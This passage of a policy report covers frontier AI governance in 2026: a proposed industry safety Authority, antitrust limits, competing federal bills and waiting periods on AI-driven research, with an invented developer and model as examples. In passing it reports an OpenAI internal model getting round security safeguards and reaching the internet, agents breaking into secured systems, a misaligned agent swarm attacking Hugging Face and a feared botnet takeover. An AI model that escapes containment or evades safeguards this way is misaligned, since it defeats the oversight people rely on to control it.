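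### What FINRA has and the Authority would lack

The comparison with FINRA breaks down at the points where FINRA relies on the law:

| Feature | FINRA | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public | Undecided, with no law to compel a developer to join |
| Rules | Binding on members, after SEC review | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors, with no legal force of their own |
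| Examinations | Regular inspections, with power to demand records and testimony | Possibly its own tests, with access only by agreement |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Not yet set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC and then a federal court | Not yet set out |
| Supervision | The SEC reviews its rules and inspects its work | None planned |

Compulsory membership matters most, because the sanctions depend on it. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't go on dealing with the public, but if the Authority expelled Larkfield, it could go on selling Heron without the Authority's approval. Members could strengthen the sanctions by agreeing in advance, in a contract that a court could enforce, to pay fines and open their records. But a company that expected a large fine might never sign, and one that had signed might leave before its next dangerous model was ready.

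FINRA also has enough members that no single broker pays more than a small part of its budget, so losing one has little effect on its income. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the Authority's costs equally, it would lose a third of its income by expelling one of them. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, a rule the Authority could copy without waiting for Congress. The Authority could also ask its founders to pay several years' costs in advance, so that none of them could threaten to stop paying after a bad result.

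The Authority could still be useful without these powers. If developers mainly need reassurance that the others are testing too, as in a Stag Hunt, a trusted body that confirms who has done the tests might be enough. Customers and insurers could also make its approval valuable by asking for it. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each developer gains by skipping the tests whatever the others do, a body that developers can leave won't change their decision.

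李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but the Authority might include them later if their models reached a capability level it had set. xAI isn't one of the three founders, although Musk signed the Accord. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, though leaving them out is understandable if they are less capable. A company can add safeguards after release to a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

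### What rivals can lawfully agree on

Competitors that write rules together also risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, almost automatically. They judge most others, usually including technical standards, by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

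Good intentions are not a defence to an antitrust claim. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't decide that competition is dangerous and then agree to stop it. AI companies that agreed to delay releasing their models on safety grounds would be making a very similar argument.

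Antitrust law can also protect safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-reducing technology, and the companies settled. Without such an agreement, one of them might have sold a cleaner car sooner. AI developers that agreed on a single testing method could do similar harm if the agreement stopped any of them from using a better one.

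Without a waiver, the likely position for developers is roughly this:

| What developers might do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share jailbreaks and security flaws | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Write a common test method or incident form that each may adopt | Low, if the process is open and the benefits are real |
| Ask Congress together for a binding law | Very low, because the law protects joint lobbying |
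| Delay a model on their own initiative | Very low, because there is no agreement |
| Agree to wait for an independent test before release | Uncertain; a short wait tied to the test is easier to defend |
| Agree to stop training or postpone releases | High, because it resembles a limit on output |
| Agree not to supply chips or computing power to developers without approval | High, because it resembles a boycott |

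Much of the Authority's planned work is in the low-risk rows. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks also has good support, since the FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A standards body that is open and balanced and offers a right of appeal can also get some protection under a 2004 law. Courts must then weigh the body's benefits, and if it has notified the government and loses, it pays only actual damages rather than triple. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part in the body.

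Companies would need some form of permission for the riskier rows. Trump's signature on the Accord doesn't provide it, because a president can't suspend the antitrust laws by signing a joint statement. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it intends to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't stop a rival from suing. As a stronger option, the president can use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement for national defence, which gives companies that follow it a legal defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably work. Congress could also pass an exemption or impose the rule itself, in which case the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything.

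FINRA avoids most of this antitrust difficulty because the SEC oversees it. Courts sometimes hold that securities law displaces antitrust law where Congress has put a federal agency in charge of the conduct and the agency actively supervises it. The three companies are going ahead without government oversight, which would have been their best protection in court.

### Would the incumbents write rules that exclude their rivals?

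Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he objects to who writes the rules, who takes part and whose interests the rules serve, not to having guardrails. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has similarly accused the companies of using their safety campaign to burden competitors with costs. The FTC would help decide whether the Authority broke antitrust law and whether its members had kept their promises under the Accord.

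Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, can happen without bad faith, because companies naturally write rules that match what they already do. If approval cost $10 million a year, Larkfield would spend 0.5 per cent of its $2 billion revenue on it, but a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 20 per cent. A rule might also require something that only a large company has, such as a board committee or a team of internal auditors.

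Companies have used safety standards in this way before. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with their supporters, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its widely used code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to what they had done. In another case, a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers cast doubt on the safety of a small manufacturer's boiler device in an opinion that a rival company's executive had helped to draft. The Court held the Society liable in 1982. Victims of such conduct have a remedy, but in these cases it came years after the damage.

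Smaller developers have already complained of being left out. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that they were unhappy with rules the government was discussing with the largest companies at the White House but not publishing. The Cato Institute likewise points out that companies that had no say in the Accord may eventually have to follow it.

The companies can reasonably reply that if the first evaluations leave out Meta and most open-weight developers, the Authority's rules will at first burden its founders and not their rivals. Someone also has to write the first version, and few people outside the largest developers have tested models at this level. Gomez has an interest in the outcome too, because Cohere's safety framework had the fewest elements of the twelve that METR compared, so Cohere would have more work to do than most under almost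 any serious standard.

But this reply becomes weaker over time. The Authority would set the capability level at which its rules applied to other companies, so the founders could have a large say in when their competitors took on the burden of compliance. If customers, insurers or governments began to insist on the Authority's approval, staying outside would become expensive even though membership was voluntary. The Accord also suggests that its steps might become law, which would favor the companies that wrote them because they would already comply.

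The best protection is to limit the founders' control from the start. The Authority could publish its draft rules for comment, give smaller developers and outsiders a majority of the votes, charge fees according to revenue, and base its thresholds on a model's measured abilities instead of the company's size or structure. It could also let a rejected developer appeal to someone the founders don't pay. Critics of self-regulation such as Bill Gates, who said in September that it wasn't enough for AI, would still object that the companies could change these terms later. Only a government could prevent that, or make developers that refused to join meet the same standard.

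## Federal bills that would let the US government stop a model

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress and one AI company drafted proposals that would let the US government inspect a model even if its developer refuses to hand it over, and stop a release. An industry body has neither power. None of the proposals has become law.

### What only a government can do

A government can require Larkfield, the invented developer of the model Heron, to hand over unpublished test results, and fine the company if it refuses. It can impose the same duty on developers that would never join an industry body. It also has classified knowledge of weapons and the groups that want them, so its officials may recognise a danger in results that look harmless to Larkfield. If Larkfield ignores their warnings, the government can order it to stop.

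The US government has already halted two models without a specific law for doing so. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls led Anthropic to cut off access to two models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, argued that the episode showed the need for a transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate way to deal with such risks. A new statute could therefore limit the government's power as well as add to it.

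### The four proposals

The most detailed of these bills is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles on 7 October. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) calls for federal safety standards and an independent audit before release.

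Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico first reported on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) notes that the full text was unpublished as of 23 October. Anthropic has promised to revise the bill, so the details may change.

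*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new agency is ready to regulate it, according to their official summary.

| | FRONTIER Act | Cantwell's framework | Anthropic's draft | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger developers | AI that could cause catastrophic harm | The largest developers; Anthropic's June framework suggested models above 10²⁵ operations | Superintelligent AI, plus a temporary pause on advanced AI |
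| Testing | By the developer, under federal minimum requirements | Continuous, against federal standards | By the developer, for serious risks | Agency monitors models throughout their lifecycle |
| Outside evaluation | Annual audit; the biggest developers also need a licensed verifier | Independent audit before release | Periodic, by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Model reviews under the new agency's rules |
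| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Release waits for the audit | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Congress, through the ban, which the agency enforces |
| Required showing | Imminent catastrophic risk | To release: an audit confirming that the model meets the standards | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | That the AI meets the definition of superintelligence; none for the pause |
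| Procedure | Provisional order, hearing, final order, court review | Audit first, then release | Lawsuit in Washington, DC | Pause until the agency has rules and a review process |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million and prison for defying an order | "Consequences" | June framework: fines that rise with repeat violations and revenue | Corporate "death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison |
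| Preemption | State rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Not among the six principles | The same three subjects | None in the official summary |

The Sanders–Casar definition of artificial superintelligence may cover more than the term implies. In the bill's summary, it includes AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria in the bill, including the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did that in July, so the ban might apply to models that already exist, depending on how many of the criteria a system must meet. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's office, justifies the pause partly by citing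 the companies' earlier promises to stop if their safeguards fell behind.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The Act sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. This definition could cover a well-funded start-up whose revenue is too low to meet California's $500 million test. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI.

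Suppose Larkfield has earned $4 billion and spent $6 billion over the three years. As a large developer, it would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. If it were very large, it would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough, a question the Illinois audit mostly leaves open. The verifier would assess whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

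The Act would also improve incident reporting. A loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and the developer would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this rule.

To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing the order, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It can cover training and internal use as well as release, and normally extends to later models that the developer trains substantially on the suspended model's outputs.

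Larkfield would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that to hold it and decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep Heron suspended for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. Larkfield could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but it would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

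The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day. If a two-month head start were worth $20 million to Larkfield, two days of fines at the maximum rate would cancel it out. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The Act has a gap below its emergency threshold. A verifier might conclude that a model's risks outweigh its benefits without thinking that a catastrophe is imminent. The developer would then have to explain what it planned to do about the problem, but the Act sets no penalty for doing too little. It leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

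### Heron under Anthropic's draft

Suppose an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department finds that Heron can break into a records system used by many hospitals and disable it without human direction. The evaluator estimates $2 million of damage per hospital and one death or serious injury for every ten hospitals.

If the attack reached 400 hospitals, it would cause $800 million of damage and 40 casualties. Both figures are below the draft's thresholds, so the government couldn't block Heron. At 600 hospitals, the attack would cause $1.2 billion of damage and 60 casualties, which are both above the thresholds. The case would therefore depend on whether the attack could spread to more than 500 hospitals, which nobody could estimate with much confidence.

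The risk must also be imminent. If a criminal gang would need three months to get round Heron's safeguards, a judge might decide that the danger was real but not imminent. The FRONTIER Act has the same casualty and damage figures, but defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which seems to cover a risk that exists now even if an attack is months away. Neely expects the meaning of "imminent" and the burden of proof to decide how much Anthropic's bill achieves.

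If the evaluator thinks Heron meets the test, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that neither Commerce nor any other federal agency could then suspend the model on its own. Commerce officials would have to ask a judge in the federal district court in Washington to do so.

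Suppose Commerce hears on day 3, files its case on day 13 and wins on day 27. If Larkfield released Heron on day 7, customers would have had it for 20 days. Courts can grant temporary orders much faster, and Anthropic's June framework suggested fast-tracked lawsuits and provisional measures as options. But if Larkfield had published Heron's weights on day 7, even an order on day 8 would have come too late.

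### The comparison with aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards.

The FAA regulates aircraft through licensing. A manufacturer must show that a new design meets the agency's safety standards, and an airline can't carry passengers in the aircraft until the FAA approves it. The FAA can also ground an aircraft later. Under Anthropic's October draft, by contrast, a developer may release its model unless the government persuades a judge to stop it.

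Anthropic's proposals in June went further than its October draft. In the framework that accompanied Amodei's essay, Anthropic (2026) suggested that an agency could bar a developer from deploying further models if it had skipped a required evaluation or denied the evaluator enough time or access. Officials could prove such a violation without predicting a catastrophe. Accounts of the October draft describe blocking only for imminent risks.

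OpenAI's proposal from the same period is even weaker on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's evaluator couldn't block a deployment, whereas the government could under Anthropic's framework.

Cantwell's framework is the closest of the four to aviation regulation, because developers couldn't release a model until it had been audited. But aviation already has detailed, tested standards, while federal experts would first have to write the ones for AI. Cantwell's standards would cover development as well as release, since she wants them to address agents that escape from secure testing environments. A licence that covered only release would do nothing about a model that escaped during testing.

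### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. Under Cantwell's framework, the developer has that burden, because a model can't advance without a successful audit. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would normally have it, because it would be asking the court for an order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, although the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. In court, the developer must show that the final order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Judges usually give officials some latitude under that standard, so they could well uphold an order based on mixed evidence.

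The Sanders–Casar pause would apply without the government having to prove anything about a particular model. But to send someone to prison for breaking the ban, prosecutors would have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and an imprecise definition of superintelligence would make that harder.

A calculation shows how much the burden can matter. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that releasing Heron now would lead to the attack on 600 hospitals, and that a three-month delay would give the hospitals time to fix their systems. The delay would cost Larkfield and its customers $60 million. It would prevent an expected $240 million in damage (20 per cent of $1.2 billion), which is four times its cost, not counting the casualties.

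A judge who required proof that the attack was more likely than not would still allow the release. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 5 per cent, so such a judge would decide wrongly whenever the chance was between 5 and 50 per cent. A judge might instead accept a 20 per cent chance as an imminent risk, but none of the proposals specifies what probability is high enough.

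Licensing can also err by delaying a model when the delay costs more than the expected damage from releasing it. If Larkfield had to show that the chance of an attack was below 1 per cent, a model with a 2 per cent chance would have to wait, even though the expected damage would be $24 million, less than half the cost of the delay. The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is therefore strongest when the possible harm is very large or irreversible.

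The burden of proof also affects how hard developers look for danger. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer may prefer not to run tests that could supply the proof. A developer that has to prove its model is safe has a reason to test it, but also a reason to choose easy tests. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by giving verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems, but only at very large developers, so Larkfield would have no verifier.

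### Are the thresholds too high?

Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused damage on the scale of the thresholds. The thresholds apply to future risk, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, but they would have to predict one from much less serious incidents.

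High thresholds protect companies from officials who might use the power for political reasons. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since CNA reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, four months before the suspension of its models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

Requiring stronger evidence for stronger government action would be better than setting one high threshold. The government could have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent before imposing a long suspension, but only that an evaluation is missing or inadequate before delaying a release for a few weeks. Anthropic's June framework already contains most of this idea.

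### Would the government have the expertise?

The Commerce Department would need people who can judge whether a test of a new model is meaningful, and most of them work for AI companies. An earlier draft of the legislation, from June, would have given the department's AI testing centre, CAISI, $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, which averages at least 33 times CAISI's proposed annual funding.

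The FRONTIER Act sets no budget. It creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and changes to models. The only funding it provides is a registration fee to cover the cost of running the register. Unless Congress provides money separately, that isn't a serious plan for supervising companies of this size.

Supporters reply that licensed private verifiers would supply much of the expertise. Fathom, which welcomed the bill, describes it as a way to build a competitive market in verification. But the government would still need enough experts of its own to notice a bad verifier. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The Act lets the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to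 be inadequately protected, but it also shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which gives them one less reason to be careful.

### Should federal law replace state law?

In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress shouldn't preempt state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest proposals in Anthropic's framework. Anthropic's October draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Whether the draft is consistent with the June position depends on how strong the final bill is. According to published accounts, the draft gives the government a narrower power to block models than Anthropic described in June.

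The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers the same subjects, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. In return, the public would get broader incident reports, annual audits nationwide and much larger fines. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and sue to enforce the federal rules. The Act doesn't include whistleblower protection or list it among the preempted subjects, so state protections would probably survive.

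States would lose the ability to go further. For example, the Act would probably prevent California from requiring the independent testing its expert group has recommended. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that critics of the June draft objected to states losing their say over how companies build models, which the critics consider most important for safety.

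The ban on state rules also creates a timing problem because it has no delayed start, while developers would get up to a year to publish a federal framework or hire an auditor. California might therefore have to stop enforcing parts of SB 53 before anything replaced them. The sponsors intend the ban to cover existing laws, although the clause refers to "new" obligations and could be read as sparing them.

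Supporters of preemption argue that one rule is cheaper and clearer than many. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework would bring little benefit unless it replaced the state patchwork. So far the three state laws are similar enough that the savings would be modest. A federal minimum that states could exceed would keep most of the benefit to the public, though it would not give companies the certainty of a single rule.

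### The cost to innovation

Amodei acknowledges in his essay that regulators of a new technology often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that the technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. But he argues that the risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

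The proposals would slow developers by very different amounts. The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to get permission before a release, and its heaviest duties would fall on companies that can easily afford them. Cantwell's audit could delay every new model it covers, and the Sanders–Casar pause would stop advanced development until an agency was set up.

The FRONTIER Act may be too cautious about burdening small companies. The Under Secretary can raise its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but can't lower them. Anthropic expects that training a dangerous model may take less computation over time. If it does, such models could fall outside the Act, and only Congress could change the Act to cover them.

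### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

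The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees in July and no later action as of September. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.

Trahan is already rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add audits of recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI). Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

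Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security to have the power to order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relays a report that disagreements with Anthropic held it up, apparently over whether the Commerce Department should have continuing powers to seek injunctions. The details are uncertain because the source is second-hand.

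Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep their authority over the subject.

Even if united, the Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that end a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", and overriding his veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trahan's weaker preemption clause should please Democrats who want to protect state laws, but it could lose her some of the Republican votes she would need.

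## Waiting periods and other limits on the pace of development

Most of the powers in these federal proposals apply to a single model after someone suspects it is dangerous. Some people inside the AI companies want a broader limit on how fast models improve. They worry most about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, people may not have time to study one model before it has helped build another.

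### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essays

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees from every US frontier AI company signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self improvement*). The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. This committed the companies to little, because the signatories were requesting only the means to slow down.

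AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level arrive in a given country or worldwide. One reader of the letter, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to braking and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Another reader admitted they had no idea how to measure the speed limit.

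In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

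His argument depends on what researchers could do with extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Today's models give researchers plenty to study. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

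He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common standards and limits for developers in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would need government support because agreements to slow down raise antitrust problems.

### Five principles for a law

In his second essay, dated 30 November, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes much of it, and *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile Hot Air column, summarises the last two principles in more detail.

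- Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or a licensed private body would test frontier models for dangers such as hacking, biological risks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
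- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen this wait.
- An agency such as CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would set safety and security requirements for different levels of capability. It could block any model that reached a level without meeting the requirements.

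The last principle in the November outline would let the government stop Heron, the model that could attack hospitals, because the model's safeguards were too weak for its abilities. This goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers in October, under which the government could have stopped Heron only by persuading a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

The outline also lets states set stricter rules than federal law in most areas, whereas the October draft would have overridden several kinds of state rule. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports with approval that a developer that complied with the law could still be liable for harm caused by carelessness.

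Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the essay very good but said people should judge Anthropic by its actions, according to Common Dreams (2026). The October draft is the only federal bill he has seen the company support, and it contained none of the new ideas. He proposed testing the company by writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it. Until then, the outline is a better guide to what Amodei considers necessary than to what his company will lobby for.

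### What a wait would do to research

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study a new model before developers used it to help design another. Research on safety and security would probably be exempt, so developers could still use the model for that work during the waiting period.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, finishes a new model every 120 days. If it must wait 14 days before using each new model for capability research, it can use its newest model on the remaining 106 days, or 88 per cent of the cycle. The third column below gives this share for each waiting period. The share doesn't measure how much progress would slow, because Larkfield keeps its researchers, its computers and its previous model during the wait. The last two columns give estimates of the slowdown under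 two invented assumptions about how much faster research goes with the newest model than with the previous one.

| Wait | Days the newest model is free | Share of the cycle | Research lost if the newest model is 1.25 times as fast | Research lost if it is 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 106 | 88% | 2% | 9% |
| 60 days | 60 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 90 days | 30 | 25% | 15% | 60% |

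With a 60-day wait and the smaller improvement, Larkfield spends half the cycle at a speed of 1 and half at 1.25. Its average speed is 1.125, 10 per cent below the 1.25 it would have without a wait. If the newest model is five times as fast as the previous one, the same wait reduces the average by 40 per cent. A fixed wait therefore has little effect while models improve in small steps, but a large effect when a new model is much better than the previous one.

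The waiting period also has more effect as development cycles get shorter. If Larkfield finished a model every 60 days, a 60-day wait would keep it one generation behind in its own research. If it finished one every 20 days, the same wait would keep it three generations behind. This is the best feature of the proposal, because the limit would tighten as development sped up without anyone having to measure the speed.

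The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is the weak point. Larkfield could train a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, and claim that none of them had to wait. A law could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that went through a waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor. The law would also have to cover unfinished versions of a model, which may be useful for research before training ends.

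### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done voluntarily

Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Anthropic took a larger step when it delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale internal research has continued in the meantime. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also begun requiring the most sensitive models to run only on restricted groups of computers.

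Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. But it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models in November. The company's head of product management for research explained that "we called for pacing, not pausing", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

OpenAI stopped more abruptly in September, when it paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports OpenAI's statement that the pause hurt its competitive position. Unlike this pause, which responded to an accident, a waiting period would apply to every major new model.

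On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems can exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems cross each successive threshold. They also wanted common standards, so that companies that take longer over testing don't lose out to faster rivals. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that they gave no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. The OpenAI proposal is closest to Amodei's fifth principle, and it would need the same kind of agency to set the thresholds.

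### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic provides the best outside evidence. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. If the pace has doubled, AI would be adding the equivalent of about 0.8 years of progress at the old rate to every year, and other changes would be adding 0.2.

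These figures are less certain than they look. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to limit. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which most research doesn't have.

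Measures of individual work show much larger gains. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* cites Anthropic's finding that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Since the company's overall progress has only about doubled, either employees overestimate how much AI helps them or something else, such as the computing power available for experiments, limits its effect.

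AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but people still direct the work. Full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part, has not happened. Amodei says that today's models can't do it, but that models may be able to in the near future. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This evidence is a good reason to prepare a limit now, since passing a law takes time, but it is little help in deciding whether the wait should be 14, 60 or 200 days.

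### Would anyone use the time well?

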